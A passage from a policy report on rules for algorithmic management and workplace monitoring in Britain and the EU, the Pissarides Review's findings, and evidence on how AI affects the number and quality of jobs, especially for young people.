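The directive bans some uses of data outright. A platform may not process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, or collect data while they are neither working nor offering to work. It may not try to predict whether they will join a union, or infer their ethnic origin, migration status or health. It may not identify people by comparing their faces or fingerprints with a database. This ban probably still allows a platform to compare a courier's selfie with the courier's own stored photograph, the kind of check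 that Pa Edrissa Manjang challenged in Britain.

Samir would be in a stronger position under these rules. The platform would have to tell him in advance the grounds on which it could close an account, the main factors its software considers, and how much weight each factor carries. A human would have to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close his account, so software could not lock him out while he waited for an investigator to review the case. He would get written reasons by the day the decision took effect, and could discuss them with a contact person who had the necessary training and authority.

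Drivers would also benefit as a group. Platforms must seek workers' views on the data protection impact assessment and give the assessment to workers' representatives. Every two years, platforms must evaluate the effects of automated decisions, including on equal treatment, with the representatives' involvement. Such an evaluation could show that a fraud check wrongly flags more night drivers than day drivers. A platform that finds a high risk of discrimination must act to prevent it, which can mean changing the system or switching it off. Staff who oversee the software must have the power to override its decisions, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.

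The directive also requires platforms to inform workers and their representatives before any change that affects working conditions, the organisation of work or the monitoring of performance. This covers any update with these effects, whatever the supplier calls it. Platforms must also consult the representatives of those in an employment relationship before introducing or substantially changing these automated systems. EU-OSHA (2024), the European agency for health and safety at work, adds that platforms may not use automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on platform workers. Workers may also take their ratings to another platform, whereas the Taylor Review only wanted the British government to encourage this.

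The British and European approaches leave out different people. A British duty to consult would cover the keystroke logger at Ruth's insurer, but the directive would not, because the insurer is not a platform. A self-employed courier has rights under the directive but would have none under the British duty.

These rights also depend on national governments, which had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into law. It is unclear how many of the 27 did so. In August, *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026) described progress across the EU as slow. The Czech government had published a draft, but expected its main provisions to take effect on 1 January 2027, a month late. Germany's upper house asked the federal government for a bill on 25 September, but Germany had published no draft by 28 September, according to Eurofound (2026). Before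 the deadline, CMS's *From gig to guarantee* reported that Hungary had taken no steps. Britain can copy the European text, but because of these delays it will have to wait for evidence on how the rules work.

### How people responded

Unions want the duty to consult. The CWU supports a statutory code only as a supplement to that duty and thinks guidance alone would not be enough. It wants employers to give representatives the impact assessments and details of any automated decisions. It also wants workers to have ownership interests in the data employers collect about them, and a share of any productivity gains through better pay or shorter hours. These demands go well beyond the pledge. The union accepts that monitoring can help with safety, security, training and fraud prevention, but says such good examples are the exception among its members.

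The TUC argues that employers introduce these systems without the consultation that would make them work. It cites a 2020 survey of 7,500 members of the union Prospect, in which more than 70 per cent had no confidence in how their employers involved them in decisions about technology. The survey is six years old and covered only union members, so it is weak evidence about the whole workforce, but it does suggest that union recognition has not been enough to give people a say.

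Employers' groups have been more guarded. The BRC considers the duty the most burdensome option and says the threshold for consulting is unclear, which is a fair criticism given the delivery firm's year of updates. The CBI (2026) was still collecting its members' views in late July. The CWU expects businesses to oppose the duty.

Lawyers have concentrated on what employers would need to do. Lees says a duty to consult would add another layer of oversight for international companies, which already deal with British and European data protection law, the EU's AI Act and, in some countries, works councils (elected staff bodies), which she warns can take a long time to consult. She wants practical examples of which tools would trigger the duty, particularly as companies adopt AI agents. Gillham, Pati and Alam (2026), in *Monitoring Technologies in UK Workplaces*, ask whether the proposals would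 bring clarity or only more complexity. Browne Jacobson, another law firm, advises employers to audit their existing tools now, check their impact assessments and make sure that human oversight is genuine.

Lees also believes that most employers that introduce monitoring will already be carrying out an impact assessment. If so, sharing it with representatives would take little extra work, and the argument over the burden of a duty is mainly about time spent negotiating. The government is less confident that employers follow the existing rules. The duty would mean more work for an employer with no assessment, because that employer had been neglecting its existing obligations.

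Researchers at the University of Southampton reach a similar conclusion to the unions. They argue in a policy brief that Britain lacks targeted rules on algorithmic management, that the existing patchwork of laws does not protect people well, and that the law should give workers a say over these technologies.

The government has promised to publish a response but has given no date. On 3 December 2026, nine weeks after the consultation closed, Hodge (2026), in *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools*, still described the question as under consideration. A code could come fairly quickly once ministers decide, because the power to issue one already exists. A duty to consult would take longer because Parliament would first have to pass an Act.

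## How do the reviews treat AI's effects on the number and quality of jobs?

When the Taylor Review appeared in 2017, Britain had plenty of jobs, and the debate was about how many of them were decent. Taylor's panel thought forecasts of job losses from automation varied too widely to act on. By 2026, ministers were at least as worried about whether there would be enough jobs, especially for people starting their careers, as about job quality. They have created a research unit, an economics institute and a minister for the future of work, although the evidence that AI is reducing employment is still mixed.

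The fullest British study of AI and work came between these two periods and was mainly about job quality. Christopher Pissarides, a London School of Economics economist who shared a Nobel prize for work on what slows the matching of people to jobs, led the three-year, £1.8 million inquiry into automation and working life, funded by the Nuffield Foundation. The final report is the Institute for the Future of Work's *The Pissarides Review into the Future of Work and Wellbeing* (2025).

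The researchers chose not to add to existing forecasts, such as Osborne and Frey's 2013 estimate that 35 per cent of UK jobs were at high risk. They argued that such estimates are of little use for understanding the jobs that remain.

### What firms told the Pissarides Review

The Review surveyed senior executives at 1,012 firms with at least 20 employees. It asked whether, in the previous three years, the firm had introduced "AI, robotic, or automated" equipment for physical tasks, or similar software for cognitive ones. About 79 per cent said yes to each question, and 864 firms had introduced at least one.

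| Effect reported by firms that had adopted the technology | Number of firms |
|---|---|
| Created new jobs | 684 |
| Eliminated or replaced jobs | 483 |
| Increased demand for new skills | 717 |
| Reduced the need for some skills | 466 |

These figures count firms, so they do not show whether the total number of jobs rose or fell. A company that hired two data analysts and cut forty clerks would appear in both of the first two rows. Of the executives, 69 per cent thought the technology had improved job quality and 5 per cent thought it had made it worse.

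The Pissarides survey's 79 per cent adoption figure describes automation in fairly big companies. The survey counted any automated software, left out the smallest firms and deliberately included many large ones, so over a third of its sample had 500 or more employees. By contrast, the UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) reports that only around one firm in five uses AI or plans to.

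The more original findings concern management. The researchers measured how far each firm informed and consulted staff about new technology, trained them and involved them in decisions, and called the combination "high-involvement" management. Firms that scored well were more likely to report that technology had added jobs and improved them. Their executives also had a more favourable opinion of the technology, and executives with more favourable opinions were more likely to adopt it. According to the Review, a one-step rise on the scale of favourable opinion was associated with nearly three times the probability of adopting cognitive software. This figure must refer to the odds, since a probability of 79 per cent cannot triple. Tripling the odds would raise a firm's chance of adopting from 50 per cent to about 75 per cent.

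Executives' enthusiasm for technology was associated with better jobs in places where education and internet access were above average, and with worse jobs where they were below average.

### What employees told it

A second survey asked 5,368 employees how technology had changed 18 aspects of their jobs, such as pay, workload and the chance to learn. The researchers also ran 12 focus groups with 84 workers in total, according to the Institute for the Future of Work's *Taking work, or changing work?* (2025).

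Employees were less positive about technology than executives. Over half said it had given them more chances to learn, and 41 per cent said it had made communication with colleagues easier, but 44 per cent said it had increased surveillance. The effects differed by type of technology.

| Technology | What frequent users said had improved | What they said had worsened |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digital tools, such as computers and video calls | Learning, flexibility, use of their own ideas | Career prospects |
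| Wearable devices | Pay, predictable hours, fairness of appraisals, career prospects | Workload, repetition, safety, antisocial hours, monitoring, job security |
| AI software | Pay, decision-making power, use of their own ideas, career prospects | Job security |
| Robots | Pay, predictable hours, fairness of appraisals, career prospects | Job security |

On this evidence, AI improves many features of a job. Yet people who often used AI, robots or wearables scored lower on a standard measure of health-related quality of life, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. People who often used ordinary digital tools scored higher. The researchers suspect that fear of job loss outweighs the improvements. If they are right, the number of jobs and their quality are hard to separate, because people who expect to lose their jobs can suffer while still employed.

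One manager in the focus groups described effects on both the number and quality of jobs. Her company had decided it didn't need someone to write its content, so that job had gone, and her own had become more tiresome because she now spent her time proofreading what the AI produced.

Both surveys were carried out at a single point in time. They relied on people's memory of changes and compared those who use a technology with those who do not. Only about a fifth of employees used AI often, and they may have differed from everyone else in ways the researchers could not measure. The Review says it cannot tell whether the anxiety will fade with familiarity, as it may have done with earlier computers.

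The Review also used a measure based on the work of the economist Amartya Sen, who judged wellbeing by people's freedom to live a life they value. Its questionnaire asked whether people were able to feel settled, have friendship and support, be independent, achieve things and enjoy themselves. Scores were higher among people with employer-provided training or access to a union or staff forum. Men and women had similar scores once the researchers allowed for other differences, except among frequent users of AI, where men scored clearly higher.

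### Regions and skills

The Review's Disruption Index scores 33 regions of England from 0 to 1 on technological change and on readiness for it. The first score combines 11 indicators, such as venture capital and job adverts that ask for technical skills. The second combines 16, including qualifications and download speeds. For each indicator the lowest region gets 0, the highest gets 1, and the others fall between them in proportion.

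In 2020 western inner London scored 0.70 for technological change, while Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly scored 0.06. Gaps in readiness were much narrower, so the researchers concluded that many places have capable people but lack the investment to use them. Between 2016 and 2020, venture capital for technology firms rose from £2.5 billion to £6.1 billion, and the top five regions' share rose from 81 to 85 per cent. The amount going to other regions still nearly doubled, from about £475 million to £915 million.

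The index is a limited guide to working conditions. Its data end before ChatGPT's release. It tracks investment and vacancies, so a region with a low score may still have many warehouses that use scanners.

The researchers also analysed tens of millions of job adverts. They identified 174 new skills and found that employers increasingly want people with both social and technical skills, in computing and other jobs.

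### What it recommended, and what followed

Some of the Review's more than twenty recommendations would change where public money goes. One would require firms that claim research tax credits to consider the effect on good jobs in Britain. Another would let small firms deduct up to 130 per cent of training costs from taxable income. For a company that pays corporation tax at 25 per cent and spends £10,000 on training, the extra 30 per cent would save £750, which may not persuade many firms to start training.

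The table follows the proposals closest to this report's subject.

| Recommendation, January 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A Future of Work Unit in the Cabinet Office | AI and the Future of Work Unit, set up in the technology department in January 2026 |
| A dedicated minister | Minister for the Future of Work, appointed in July 2026 |
| A "Responsible Innovation and AI Act", under which firms, starting with large ones, would assess effects on work in advance | No Act |
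| A Fair Work Agency that can gather information and enforce rights | Open, but some powers are not yet in force |
| A wider government review of surveillance technology, to cover other kinds of automation | The 2026 consultation kept to monitoring |

The Institute for the Future of Work's *Building government capacity for the future of work* (2026) counts the new unit and ministers as movement in the Review's direction. The Institute has an interest in saying so, and the Review's former programme director sits on the unit's expert panel. The table shows that ministers took up the proposals for new bodies within government but not the one that would put new duties on employers.

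### What the government has done about AI and jobs

The government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, the same month as the Review. The plan focused on computing power, data and AI adoption, and covered workers mainly in terms of skills and recruitment. The Review criticised it for ignoring the risk that technology would widen regional inequality, and said national AI policy had not adequately considered work, workers or wellbeing.

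A year later ministers treated jobs as a subject in its own right by launching the AI and Future of Work Unit, which will monitor AI's effects on the labour market and advise on when new policies should start (Markson, 2026). Its panel includes Mike Clancy, general secretary of the union Prospect. At the same time the UK government promised to train 10 million workers, almost a third of the workforce, in AI skills by 2030. It had delivered one million courses since the previous June. At that pace it would deliver 10 million courses some time in 2031, and would have trained 10 million workers by then only if nobody took more than one.

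In June 2026 the emphasis moved to adoption. Computer Weekly's *UK government pumps £200m into AI skills and adoption* (2026) describes a fund to help businesses train staff and use AI. The UK government's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders* added adoption plans for particular industries and "Growth Labs", where firms and regulators can try out AI together, starting with legal services. It also named the economist Simon Johnson, another Nobel laureate, as chair of a new AI Economics Institute.

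The UK government's *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026) is the prospectus for a joint institute of the Treasury and the technology department. It states that the range of plausible outcomes is wide and that evidence of AI's effects on whole firms or the economy remains limited. In July the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced an AI Taskforce for the Prime Minister, chaired by Lord Vallance.

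Research on jobs remains a small part of the spending. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) set aside £10 million a year to study how AI will reshape work, and an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. On 30 November, in UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026), the employment department said the Budget had given the AI Economics Institute a further £23 million, which may include the £10 million a year. The Labour MP Catherine Fookes had asked how the department was monitoring graduate and entry-level jobs. Its reply listed institutions and training schemes but gave no figures for either kind of job.

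Parliamentary committees have focused on different AI issues. MPs launched an inquiry into AI and the future of work in June (Ingham, 2026, *Beyond the hype*). In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights said in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that government policy had focused on growth, and cited systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. The Commons business committee then published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in the regulation of companies that build advanced models. None of the gaps is about AI's effect on employment.

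### Is AI already reducing employment?

The government's January 2026 assessment is the best guide to the evidence. It starts from an International Monetary Fund estimate that around 70 per cent of UK workers are in occupations with tasks that AI could do or enhance, against about 60 per cent in the United States. Roughly half of these UK workers have jobs in which AI is more likely to help than to replace them, because the work involves personal responsibility or because mistakes can have serious consequences. The estimate measures what AI might do, not which firms use it or what they use it for.

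Studies of job adverts find larger falls in occupations more exposed to AI. Klein Teeselink of King's College London found that UK adverts fell by 3.9 per cent for each standard deviation of extra exposure, roughly an occupation's typical distance from the average. The drop became statistically significant about seven months after the release of ChatGPT and was concentrated in well-paid occupations. But adverts returned to their original level after around 20 months, which would be surprising if improving software were steadily replacing people. The consultancy McKinsey found that adverts fell by 38 per cent between 2022 and 2025 in highly exposed occupations and by 21 per cent in less exposed ones. So more than half of the fall in highly exposed occupations matched a decline that also affected jobs with little exposure to AI.

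Evidence on employment is mixed. Using American payroll data, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 13 per cent fall in employment among early-career workers in occupations highly exposed to AI. The Yale Budget Lab found that the mix of American occupations was changing no faster than in earlier technological transitions. It suggested that higher interest rates, which began to rise before generative AI tools were public, had hit the industries exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard used detailed Danish records and found no measurable effect on earnings or hours, even for people who used AI daily.

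The studies may disagree partly because they count different things. Suppose a firm has 1,000 staff and normally replaces the 100 who leave each year. If it cuts hiring by a fifth because of AI, it hires 20 fewer people, most of whom would have been young. Its vacancies fall by 20 per cent, but its headcount falls by only 2 per cent. A study of job adverts would find a large effect, while a study of existing staff might find none.

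All of these studies also describe an earlier generation of technology. The assessment cited tests in which the best model matched or beat experts on nearly half of a set of professional tasks, and models have improved greatly since. A finding of no effect up to 2025 is therefore only weak evidence that there will be none in 2027.

### Young people

Elton (2026), in *Youth unemployment soars. How to get young people into work?*, reported that unemployment among people aged 16 to 24 was 16.1 per cent in February, the highest for a decade. In November, according to Business Quarter's *Youth employment challenges persist despite quarterly improvement* (2026), the ONS estimated that 959,000 people of that age were not in education, employment or training. The unemployment rate is a share of those who have work or are looking for it. The ONS estimate also counts people who are not looking, for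 example because they are ill or caring for someone.

The most dramatic statistic in the government's assessment is a 44 per cent fall in a single year in the number of 16- to 24-year-olds working in computer programming. Programming is among the occupations most exposed to AI, but the figure covers one age group in one occupation, so it could fluctuate for other reasons. Hospitality, which employs many young people and where AI does little of the work, accounted for 53 per cent of UK job losses between October 2024 and August 2025. Neither figure shows how much AI contributed.

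The unit has since worked with LinkedIn. SME Web (2026) quotes their finding that UK hiring in April 2026 was 14 per cent lower than a year before, and that entry-level hiring was also falling. LinkedIn's members are mostly in office and professional jobs, so the data are more useful for the question about graduates than for the one about waiters.

These numbers matter for policy because the government's main answer is training. In *Britain cannot upskill its way out of the youth jobs crisis* (2026), Mughal and Zafar of the University of Bath argue that skills will not be enough if entry-level jobs are shrinking. This seems largely right, since a course can help one applicant beat another to a vacancy but creates a vacancy only if employers were holding back for lack of skilled people. The government's Jobs Guarantee, which will include AI placements, addresses the shortage of jobs more directly.

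### The fastest adopter, with or without a say

The UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (June 2026) restated the ambition to make Britain the fastest adopter of AI in the G7. Its ministerial foreword added that AI will spread only if people are confident that it is safe and have support through the changes. The business committee made a similar point about trust in November. Confidence and support do not give workers a say in the decision to adopt AI. Ministers have targets for training 10 million workers and for rising in an international ranking, but no comparable measure of how many workers employers consult.

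In the Pissarides survey, executives were more willing to adopt AI in firms that involved staff, which gives some support to the view that consultation speeds adoption. The Institute for the Future of Work's *June Newsletter* (2026) cites ONS findings that a major barrier to adoption is that firms do not know what to use AI for. Employees could help with this because they know where the work is slow. The newsletter also describes case studies of people-centred adoption in eight organisations, and a government prize for "pro-worker" adoption.

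This evidence does not prove the case for consultation. The survey combined consultation with training and general management style, so it cannot isolate the effect of consultation. Well-run firms may simply be better at both consulting staff and buying software. Case studies chosen to show success cannot reveal how often consultation fails.

The argument against consultation is that it takes time and lets people who might lose from a system obstruct it. Retailers called the proposed duty to consult on monitoring the most burdensome option. Staff have good reason to resist if a system is meant to cut jobs, and over half of the adopting firms in the Pissarides survey had cut or replaced jobs. In those firms, an honest consultation may well slow adoption.

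The effect of delaying an AI system for consultation depends on how many employees then use it. According to the government's assessment, fewer than a third of employees use AI even in firms that have adopted it. Suppose a firm with 900 staff buys a tool that saves each user two hours a week. If 300 people use it, the firm saves 600 hours a week, so it would lose 7,800 hours of savings during a 13-week consultation. If consultation raised the number of users to 450, the firm would make up those hours 39 weeks after the purchase. If it added only 30 users, that would take nearly three years. The AI Economics Institute could estimate how much consultation increases use by comparing similar firms that introduced the same tool with and without it.

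Consultation also covers only people who already have jobs. A firm that automates by taking on fewer trainees has no redundancies to consult about, and nobody represents the trainees it would have hired. Existing staff may prefer fewer trainees to losing their own jobs. The government's new Early Careers Jobs Alliance comes closest to addressing this problem. It will map how entry-level work is changing, starting with the digital sector, and help employers to redesign junior roles without abolishing them. Its advice will not be binding, so employers can still stop hiring juniors if that is cheaper.
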